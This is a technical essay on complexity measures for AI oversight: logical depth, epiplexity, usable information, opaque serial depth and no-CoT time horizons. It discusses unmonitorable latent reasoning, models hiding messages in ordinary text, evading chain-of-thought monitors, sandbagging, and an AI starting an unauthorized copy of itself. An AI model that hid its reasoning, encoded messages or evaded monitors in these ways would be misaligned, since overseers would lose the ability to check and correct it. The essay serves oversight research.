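Decompression time, which Zenil and colleagues call a lower bound on logical depth, is more exactly an upper bound on depth at one unknown significance level. That level is the number of bits by which the compressed file and its decompressor together exceed the shortest program. Depth could be far greater at smaller levels. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) also leaves the significance level out of its estimates. Designers also make decompressors fast on every file, so decompression time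 can't show that an object is deep. For example, gzip would store the sample of 10,000 chess endgame entries uncompressed and restore it almost instantly.

### Counting small programs

For a string of a few dozen symbols, the fixed overhead of a compressed file outweighs its content. The coding theorem method avoids this by using algorithmic probability, the chance that a random program prints a given string. A theorem of Levin's says that K(x) differs from the negative logarithm of that probability by at most a constant. The method runs huge numbers of Turing machines, very simple abstract computers, and records how often each string appears:

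$$\mathrm{CTM}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of machines that print } x}{\text{number of machines that halt}}.$$

Any machine with four states and two symbols that is still running after 107 steps will never halt. Zenil and colleagues report that running all 3.7 billion machines of this size took four hours. The 9.7 trillion machines with five states took 450 days, with a cutoff at 500 steps. Once the runs are done, anyone can look up a score immediately, and *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) provides software for this. The method finds some structure that compressors miss. For example, the string 001010110101 looks random, but many small machines print it.

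Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the theorem. He argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the estimated complexities are below about 20. He calls the approach "only suggestive".

The block decomposition method extends the table to longer strings. It cuts a string into short blocks, commonly of 12 bits, and adds up

$$\mathrm{BDM}(x) = \sum_i \left[\mathrm{CTM}(x_i) + \log_2 n_i\right],$$

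where the sum runs over the different blocks and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of times block x<sub>i</sub> occurs. The result can err in either direction. With overlapping blocks, an 18-bit string of alternating zeros and ones scores 57.6 bits, more than three times its own length. Without overlap, the score ignores the order of the blocks. Only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks exist, so even at 40 bits apiece, the key table of 2.56 million random bits would score only about 190,000. A string's score also stays the same if someone rearranges its blocks, which makes the method a poor candidate for detecting how distant parts of a program depend on one another.

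Researchers have applied these methods to recorded animal actions. In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) scored 15 routes through mazes in which scout ants had found food. In earlier experiments, Reznikova had timed how long the scouts spent giving other ants directions. These are the seven routes with six turns, where 0 is a right turn and 1 is a left turn.

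| Route | Communication time (seconds) | Coding theorem score | bzip2 size (bytes) | Estimated logical depth (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 88 | 5 | 39 | 7 |
| 111111 | 90 | 5 | 39 | 7 |
| 101010 | 130 | 8 | 37 | 7 |
| 010101 | 135 | 8 | 37 | 7 |
| 010001 | 180 | 8 | 38 | 7 |
| 101101 | 200 | 8 | 38 | 7 |
| 001000 | 220 | 7 | 37 | 7 |

The compressor bzip2 produced its largest files for the two simplest routes, and its correlation with communication time over all 15 routes was zero. The coding theorem score had the highest correlation, 0.82, and it does separate the constant routes from the rest. Estimated depth had a correlation of 0.75, but it depended only on the number of turns: routes of two, three, four, five and six turns scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Its correlation shows only that ants took longer to describe routes with more turns, so it isn't evidence about depth.

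The same team also scored the choices of twelve rats, each trying to pick whichever of two holes a computer opponent had not predicted. Against the strongest of three opponents, the rats' choices had high estimated complexity but lower estimated depth than against the second opponent. This fits the original experimenters' conclusion that rats fall back on random choices when they cannot outsmart an opponent. The two measures could not have given different information here if both had tracked length.

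### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Measuring epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can use, requires a search over programs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* restricts the search to neural networks. The computing budget has to cover training the network, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running it, at roughly two operations per parameter per token.

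The simpler estimate uses the training loss curve. Let P<sub>i</sub> be the model after i steps, Z<sub>i</sub> the next piece of training data and P<sub>M</sub> the final model. The estimate is

$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right],$$

which is the area under the loss curve above its final value. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 over a million tokens and then stays there. The area is three million bits. On random data the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On a simple repeating text it might drop from 10 to 0 within 10,000 tokens, for an area of 50,000 bits.

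This estimate requires nothing beyond ordinary training, but it is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result need not be an upper or lower limit on the true value. It also relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under time limits.

The second estimate trains two models. The teacher learns from the real data, and the student learns from samples that follow the teacher's distribution. The student itself generates candidate samples from a shared random seed, so a description of its training only has to record which candidates the teacher's distribution selects. Each selection costs about as many bits as the divergence between the two models:

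$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \mathrm{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_i^{\text{student}}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. It is zero when the two models agree, which happens once neither has anything left to learn.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sum, plus small overheads, is the length of a valid description of the student, unlike the loss-curve area. The sum can still be too high, partly because it counts information the student learned early and later forgot. The paper estimates that the method takes 2.33 times the arithmetic and twice the memory of ordinary training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that, in practice, sampling from the teacher makes the method two to ten times slower than the loss-curve estimate.

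That paper compared the two estimates on four groups of datasets: cellular automata, two kinds of prediction task with hidden inputs, and natural data. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger, but the two correlated well, especially within each group. According to the paper, this correlation may not hold for other datasets or training settings.

The results on natural data look sensible. Among web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random. Qiu and colleagues also found almost no structure in random strings or trivially repeating ones, which is the result a measure of depth should give.

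One experiment resembles a reviewer's problem because some of the inputs were hidden. A model had to predict the outcome of running a chaotic cellular automaton on 32 cells for four steps, without seeing some of the starting cells. The best strategy is to infer the missing cells from the parts of the outcome already revealed. As more cells were hidden, estimated epiplexity rose and the computation needed for training grew exponentially.

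The estimates also matched how well models transferred to new tasks. Models that learned chess from records giving the final board before the moves had higher epiplexity than models that saw the moves first. After further training, both groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the first group was much better at judging which side was ahead. Similarly, a method of choosing training text raised epiplexity and improved results on other tasks. These tests concern what a model learns from a dataset, and they do not show that data with high epiplexity is hard to judge.

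The scale is also a problem for oversight, because the natural-data runs used billions of tokens and a single transcript may have 100,000. A tester could instead fine-tune an existing model on a month of transcripts and measure the area under that loss curve. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimate naturally gives a signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, so a live monitor would need a different measure.

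### Usable information

V-information measures how much an input helps a particular kind of observer answer a particular question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of models that the observer may use. If H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is the lowest average loss any model in the family can reach when predicting Y from X, the usable information is

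$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

With no limit on the family of models, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. With a limit, decrypting a message can create usable information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is tighter for simpler families. Unlike the estimates of epiplexity, the definition of usable information does not count the computation spent finding the best model.

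Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single examples. They fine-tune one model g′ with the inputs and another, g, with the inputs blanked out. The score of an example with input x and correct answer y is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

For oversight, x could be a code change and y the correct verdict. If half the changes in the training data are unsafe, the model without inputs gives each verdict a probability of 0.5. If the model that sees the change gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, the change scores 0.85 bits. If that probability is only 0.2, the score is −1.32 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative score means the model would do better by ignoring the input.

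Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the score on three language datasets with BERT, a small language model. Examples the model got right scored between 2.45 and 3.03 bits higher on average than those it got wrong. In all three datasets, errors began once scores fell to about 0.5 bits. For an evenly split choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the arithmetic means they would begin at zero instead. On a dataset of sentence pairs, scores from different random starts had a correlation above 0.85. Human annotators also agreed less on low-scoring examples. On a smaller grammar dataset, however, the correlation between scores from different models was only 0.40 to 0.65.

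The score requires two rounds of fine-tuning, after which scoring an example takes little compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the score to models that learn from examples in their prompt. Imperfect training usually makes the input look less useful than it is. The main obstacle is that the formula includes the correct verdict, so an overseer can compute the score on a labeled test set but not on a new submission.

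A low score can also have several causes. The input may lack the information, the model may be too weak to extract it, or the recorded answer may be wrong, as Ethayarajh and colleagues found for some of the hardest grammar examples. If a stronger model scores much higher on the same example, the input contained the information and the weaker model could not use it.

### Scoring an agent's transcript

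Suppose the agent that wrote the coupled logic leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, containing its written reasoning, 400 commands and the finished code. A tester first has to choose what to score. The reasoning may be long because the agent explained itself well. The commands may be few and routine. The reviewer reads the code, but the safety question is about the resulting state, which is the list of who can see which records. These four can have very different scores, so the tester should score the one that matches the question and use the same one for every transcript.

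The next step is to remove noise by replacing identifiers, timestamps and temporary file names with fixed labels. If each of the 400 commands has a random 128-bit identifier, the identifiers alone add 51,200 bits to the compressed length, probably more than the commands themselves. But a file name can also reveal a fault, and an agent could hide information in labels that look random, so the tester should also keep and score the raw transcript.

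Then the tester chooses a reference observer, such as a compressor with a set version and settings or a saved copy of a language model, and keeps it unchanged. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter descriptions to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. If a developer upgraded the reference model between tests, scores could therefore fall even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

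The tester computes the estimate on the original transcript, then on altered copies. Some copies are padded with boilerplate or random digits, and others have their pieces shuffled. The table lists the results each estimate should give, based on how it works.

| Estimate | Added boilerplate | Added random digits | Shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip length | Rises slightly if the text repeats within 32 kilobytes | Rises by about 4 bits per hexadecimal digit | Changes if repeats move into or out of the window |
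| Decompression time | Rises with size | Rises with size | Changes little |
| Block decomposition without overlap | Rises slightly | Rises, then nearly levels off | Stays the same if blocks move whole |
| Epiplexity of a set of transcripts | Changes little | Changes little | Changes if the model was learning from the order |
| Usable information about the verdict | Should stay the same, but padding may distract the model | Same as for boilerplate | Falls if the model used the order |

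Shuffling the words in a text can show that a score depends little on their order, even when the score looks well founded. Word order should matter when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but when Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in their sentence pairs, the average score kept 92% to 95% of its value. On a hate-speech dataset, 50 offensive words alone supplied 0.490 of the 0.724 bits of usable information. A monitor that recognizes unsafe code by its vocabulary could score just as well on shuffled transcripts without following any of the logic.

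Another control restricts what the observer receives. *Video-Index* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, treats shortcut-seeking models as limited observers, the weakest of which gets only the answer choices. For transcripts, the equivalent model gets only the token count and the names of the changed files. If it predicts the verdict nearly as well as a model with the full text, the test set can be solved without reading the code.

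Conditional V-information can subtract the contribution of such a shortcut. The tester trains one model on the length alone and another on both the length and the transcript, and the difference in loss measures the information the transcript adds beyond length. In the hate-speech data, the offensive words still supplied 0.482 bits to a model that already had each post's overall sentiment, so sentiment explained almost none of their predictive value. *Data Checklist* (2024) turns comparisons like this into routine tests for datasets.

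Measuring coupling needs its own control. The tester can put 200 functions of similar length from 200 unrelated code changes in one file, which keeps the size but removes the interactions. This file should score much lower than the coupled logic on a measure of coupling. Its compressed length would probably be greater, though, because functions that work together share names and data structures, which makes each one easier to predict from those before it.

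## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

An agent's transcript contains only the reasoning the model wrote. To produce each token, the model also carries out a long calculation that nobody can read directly, and a score based on the transcript misses any reasoning in that calculation. Researchers either calculate a limit on this unwritten reasoning from the model's design, or test which problems the model can solve when it has to answer immediately.

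### Circuit depth

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers and then output one token. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. Reasoning that needs more sequential steps than the stack provides therefore has to go through the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* made this argument informally. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns it into a quantity analysts can calculate.

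The starting point is circuit depth, a standard measure in complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation down into gates that each perform one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another, regardless of how many others run in parallel. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, so its depth is ten.

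The depth of a network that computes the function f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P).$$

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table with the right output for every possible input would count, and it could be shallower than the network's own computation.

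Like circuit depth, logical depth concerns how long a computation must take, but it counts every step and considers only programs close to the shortest. Circuit depth ignores the length of the description, so whatever a model stored in its weights during months of training does not increase its circuit depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden units then replace any negative result with zero.

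| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Adding four products takes two rounds. The first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs no addition. With eight units per hidden layer, each sum would take three rounds and the total would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four units to the original network would instead bring the total to 13. Depth therefore grows slowly with the width of the layers and in proportion to the number of layers.

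Nine is an upper bound because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable for a large network, so published figures for language models are upper bounds too.

### Restarting the count at readable points

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. The analyst marks some points in the circuit as readable, and the count restarts at each one. In an ordinary language model, every token is a readable point, so a 10,000-token answer has no more opaque serial depth than the computation that produces its last token.

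Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind.

| Model | Upper bound at maximum context length |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Context length affects depth even less than parameter count does. For the largest model with a context of T tokens, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T, so doubling the context adds 20.

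Calculating the bounds by hand can take several hours per model. The team also released a program that calculates them in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the difference is that the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. A mixture-of-experts model can hold many more parameters in each layer because its experts run in parallel and add little depth.

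Other designs change the count far more. The table gives the rates at which the bounds grow, leaving out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Layers × (log context + log width) |
| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | (Layers + tokens) × log width |
| Latent reasoning | Reasoning steps × layers × (log context + log width) |
| Lasting opaque memory | No limit in terms of layers, tokens or width |

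A recurrent block passes an internal state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can run through the whole text as well as up through the layers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and each step extends the unreadable path by another pass through all the layers. With an opaque memory, a model can retrieve stored internal states, modify them and store them again, so any item in the memory could be the product of an unlimited number of earlier sessions.

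The recurrent row is a worst case. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, allow an equivalent calculation that processes many tokens in parallel. Circuit depth depends on the function a model computes, not on how a company runs the model, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

### Redwood's rule for a readable bottleneck

The results depend heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point, or by asking what training pushed that point to represent. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, develop the second approach into a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Their measure is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted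 node"-separated depth.

Tokens count as a readable bottleneck under this rule if they meet four conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose.
- Its developer has not added outputs that lack such an origin.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
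- Training has not adjusted the model by passing gradients back through the tokens from later steps. The gradients are signals that show how small changes would improve the result.

Coconut, a latent reasoning method from Meta, fails because it passes on internal states that were never part of the vocabulary. "Abstract chain of thought" uses separate tokens, as ordinary writing does, but it also fails because the tokens are new and have no assigned meaning. Averaging several candidate tokens and feeding in the blend fails too, since nothing in the model's original training text corresponds to a blend.

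The third condition closes a loophole. Suppose a developer inserts a translator between a model's reasoning steps, trained to turn the model's internal state into a long passage of text and then back into the same state. Every step now passes through text, but because training rewarded the translator for preserving the state, the words may be an arbitrary code for it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count this system as deep.

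Ordinary post-training never changes the result, even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. This limitation is deliberate, because it lets a developer work out the depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use. Text notes and text messages between agents also restart the count. Changing the weights between runs doesn't add depth, but changing them repeatedly during a run does, because the weights can then carry unreadable information from one step to the next.

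Sheffield and colleagues also use a different rule for gates, allowing any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one, in a circuit of at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates. With these gates and some tighter packing, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490 for the same model. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable. For a model whose design is secret, the team recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

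### A 100-layer model

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, the approximate bound is

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nearly all of this depth comes from sums. Each layer contains three successive sums over about d numbers and one over the 4d units of its feed-forward part, which gives the four logarithms of d plus two. Comparing tokens adds a sum over 128 numbers, or seven more levels, and combining information across the context adds log<sub>2</sub> S. About eight levels remain for everything else, so the constant is 17.

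Consider a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 (2<sup>13</sup>) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2<sup>17</sup>). Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 levels, so the model has a depth of 8,600.

| Change to the model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| None | 8,600 |
| Twice the context | 8,700 |
| Twice the width | 9,000 |
| Twice the layers, or the same layers run twice per token | 17,200 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps written as text | 8,600 |
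| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 8,600,000 |

The last two rows involve about the same amount of computation, but a reader can inspect a thousand intermediate tokens in the first of them and none in the second.

### Open models and two outliers

Among open models, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

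Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling depth takes about 16 times as many parameters. Under the usual scaling recipe, parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps rising fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. At that pace, the 100-layer model's successors would take more than 30 years to reach the 8.6 million levels that latent reasoning could give it in one redesign.

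Two recent models lie well above the trend, for different reasons. One of them, Kimi-K3, replaces some of its ordinary attention with a recurrent method that carries a running state from token to token. As with Mamba, a parallel version of this method keeps the extra depth moderate. Sheffield and colleagues find the increase somewhat concerning, though probably less concerning than the same increase from additional layers.

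DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score is a false alarm. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200 along one path. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it has no room for hidden planning. Without these steps, the model's longest path is 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the score to a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better one might weigh each path by how much computation it carries. For now, an expert has to decide which steps could contain reasoning.

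### DiffusionGemma

The depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma changes by a factor of 26 depending on a single judgment. The model fills a canvas with random tokens and revises all of them over as many as 48 steps, instead of writing one token after another. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the most likely candidates.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's depth is bounded by 608,016 if the vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, and by 23,571, or 1.1 times, if they are readable. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, so about a third of that figure is more typical.

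The team then tested whether the vectors contain anything beyond readable guesses. They removed every candidate with a probability below 3%, and scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks held up. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining candidates matched the final text at that position or nearby, or were close to it in meaning. Keeping the eight most likely candidates also preserved the scores, but many of them were uninterpretable, especially in later steps.

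This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma did not need unreadable information for those benchmarks. But the unmodified model still passes on the full vectors, and it may use them differently on other tasks. Someone who reads only the final text can also miss a step. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence while writing "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the digit never appeared in the answer.

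Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as deep because training never gave its vectors a clear human meaning. Their rule can classify a model before training, whereas the experiment requires a finished model and would have to be repeated for each new one. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors much harder to read.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

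Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. Safety researchers worried that more of the model's reasoning would happen out of sight. TNW (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

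Both accounts could be true. A developer can replace 120 layers with 60 layers that run twice and keep about the same depth. Looping matters because adding loops is then far easier than adding layers. Some looped designs also feed stored results from later loops into the early layers for the next token, so depth grows with the length of the text. If Pachocki's figure covers the longest unreadable path, it would rule that out for Astra.

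His statement is still consistent with a large change. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even a doubling would equal three or four years of growth at the open-model rate. They think greater depth is a plausible cause of Astra's lower monitorability, but the public evidence does not establish it.

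### Timing the problems a model can solve in its head

Testers can measure unwritten reasoning without knowing a model's design. They forbid the model from writing a chain of thought (CoT), ask for the answer immediately, and see how hard a problem it can still solve. They measure difficulty by how long each problem takes a person. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time a person needs for problems that the model solves 50% of the time without a CoT. If a model solves 90% of one-minute problems, 50% of eight-minute problems and 10% of one-hour problems, its horizon is eight minutes.

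Gould and colleagues built a suite of such tasks for *Think Fast*, published in June 2026. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra reached that range within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every task in the suite, leaving too few hard ones to show where it starts to fail.

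AISI found a similar jump using mathematics problems alone. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December results, says that Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its work. The models AISI had tested earlier could do this only for problems estimated to take at most about six minutes. An earlier AISI review of Astra had reached a similar conclusion. The Stack reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the model could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning.

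In the *Think Fast* suite, Astra's performance was much higher on tasks that need steps in sequence, such as a chain of look-ups in which each answer says where to look next. A deeper model should improve on such tasks, so the result fits the reports of looping. But if Astra is at most two or three times as deep as its predecessors, its horizon grew by a larger factor than its depth, since the AISI figure rose more than sixfold. Either a small increase in depth lengthens the horizon a lot, or something else improved as well.

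OpenAI's November 2026 study of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. So did lower perplexity in the base model, the version that has so far learned only to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) presents further evidence for a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

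Lower perplexity is a basic goal of pretraining, and a developer can achieve it with better data or longer training, without changing the architecture. The model would learn to use its existing layers better, but its NLS depth would stay the same. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning internally while computing a single token, which also leaves NLS depth unchanged. A company that tracked only NLS depth would miss both kinds of progress.

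A horizon measures how a model performed on one set of tasks, and a better way of asking might reveal more ability. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model that answers badly without a chain of thought may not be trying, or may be hiding its ability. Extra training on similar tasks can bring the ability out, but it may also create an ability the model didn't have before. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many steps a problem needs. A student may spend most of 40 minutes on false starts, while a model that has seen thousands of similar problems uses the right method at once.

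### What a low depth does not rule out

NLS depth and time horizons describe an agent, not a particular piece of its behavior. If the same agent writes the repeated edit and the coupled logic, both get the same NLS depth. This depth is an upper bound on how much serial reasoning the agent could have done between readable tokens. It doesn't measure how much the agent did, or how hard the resulting code is to judge.

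The limit is also loose. Most of the levels in each layer are rounds of addition inside large sums, so a depth of 8,600 does not mean 8,600 steps of thought. Complexity theorists have good reason to believe that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including certain planning problems. But those results describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, and they don't identify any plan that a model with 8,600 levels couldn't work out without writing down its reasoning.

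Some hard tasks need very little serial depth. A reviewer would need years to check every set of three functions in the coupled logic, but a large enough circuit could check all 1.3 million sets at once and combine the results in 21 further levels, because 2<sup>21</sup> exceeds the number of sets. Experiments suggest that models also benefit from parallel computation. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that models can use meaningless filler tokens to do better at mathematics without a chain of thought. Filler text that is fixed in advance carries no intermediate results, so it gives the model more room to compute in parallel without lengthening the serial path.

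Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second figure, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. A thousand agents exchanging internal states could do about a thousand times as much unreadable computation as one such agent running for the same time, even if the longest path through the group were no longer than the path through the single agent.

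The case for watching serial depth is that the most worrying plans probably need many steps in a row. An AI system trying to start an unauthorized copy of itself would have to devise a strategy, look for flaws and revise it. If the system had little serial depth, much of that work would have to pass through its chain of thought. The argument is plausible for long schemes but much weaker for a single bad line of code, which might take no more planning than a good one.

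Even when a model writes its reasoning down, a reader may not understand it. The NLS rule accepts a chain of thought because of how the model originally learned to write, but later training may have given the words private meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so that no efficient test could detect them. They also cite experiments in which models had trouble evading a monitor on tasks that required a chain of thought. AISI's recent tests are less reassuring. According to 凤凰网科技, newer models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

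To check for private meanings, a developer can have another model paraphrase the reasoning every few steps and let the first model continue from the new wording. If its performance holds up, it probably wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact words. Sheffield and colleagues considered including this test in their definition but left it out because a developer can run it only after training. Frequent paraphrasing would also make the model much more expensive to run, and infrequent paraphrasing would miss a code that the model used for a few steps and then translated into a plain conclusion. Even constant paraphrasing could miss a model that used its code only on rare, important occasions.

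## Is behavior that was hard to produce also hard to check?

An overseer needs to know how much work it takes to check a result. Logical depth measures the work of producing the result, and serial depth limits how much unseen reasoning could have gone into it. Producing a result and checking it can take very different amounts of work. Some answers take years of computing to find but a microsecond to check, and a programmer can spend a minute typing ten lines of code that take centuries to judge.

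### Two primes and one multiplication

The company behind RSA encryption published RSA-896, a 270-digit number, as a challenge to find the two primes that multiply to give it. Stephen Weis of Anthropic found them in September 2026 using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and his *RSA-896* (2026) lists both, each 135 digits long. Claude adapted existing factoring software for graphics processors. The computation took ten days and about 30 processor-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026), so about 1,100 processors must have been running at any one time. The machines were otherwise idle (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

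Checking the factors takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in under a microsecond. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Thirty processor-years is about a billion seconds, so finding the factors took roughly 10<sup>15</sup> times as long as checking them.

As numbers grow, factoring them gets harder much faster than checking the factors does. The website *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, would be about 35 billion times harder with the same method. Confirming its factors would take only about five times as much work as before.

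The factors are hard to find only for someone who starts from RSA-896. Whoever made the challenge picked the primes first and multiplied them. Don Coppersmith also showed in 1996 that about half the digits of one factor are enough to compute the rest quickly. That hint is about 224 bits long, far below the few thousand bits that Bennett thought logical depth needs to be robust, so the example illustrates how much computation searching takes more than it illustrates depth in his exact sense.

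### A proof that a computer checked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid obeying them can start smoothly and still reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and needed 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 3,600 years to read that output.

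Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the human labor for the same rewriting at 132,800 hours, or more than 60 working years. Because OpenAI had already done this work, everyone else could check the proof with little effort. People still had to make sure that the Lean statement means what mathematicians set out to prove, a step that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls crucial.

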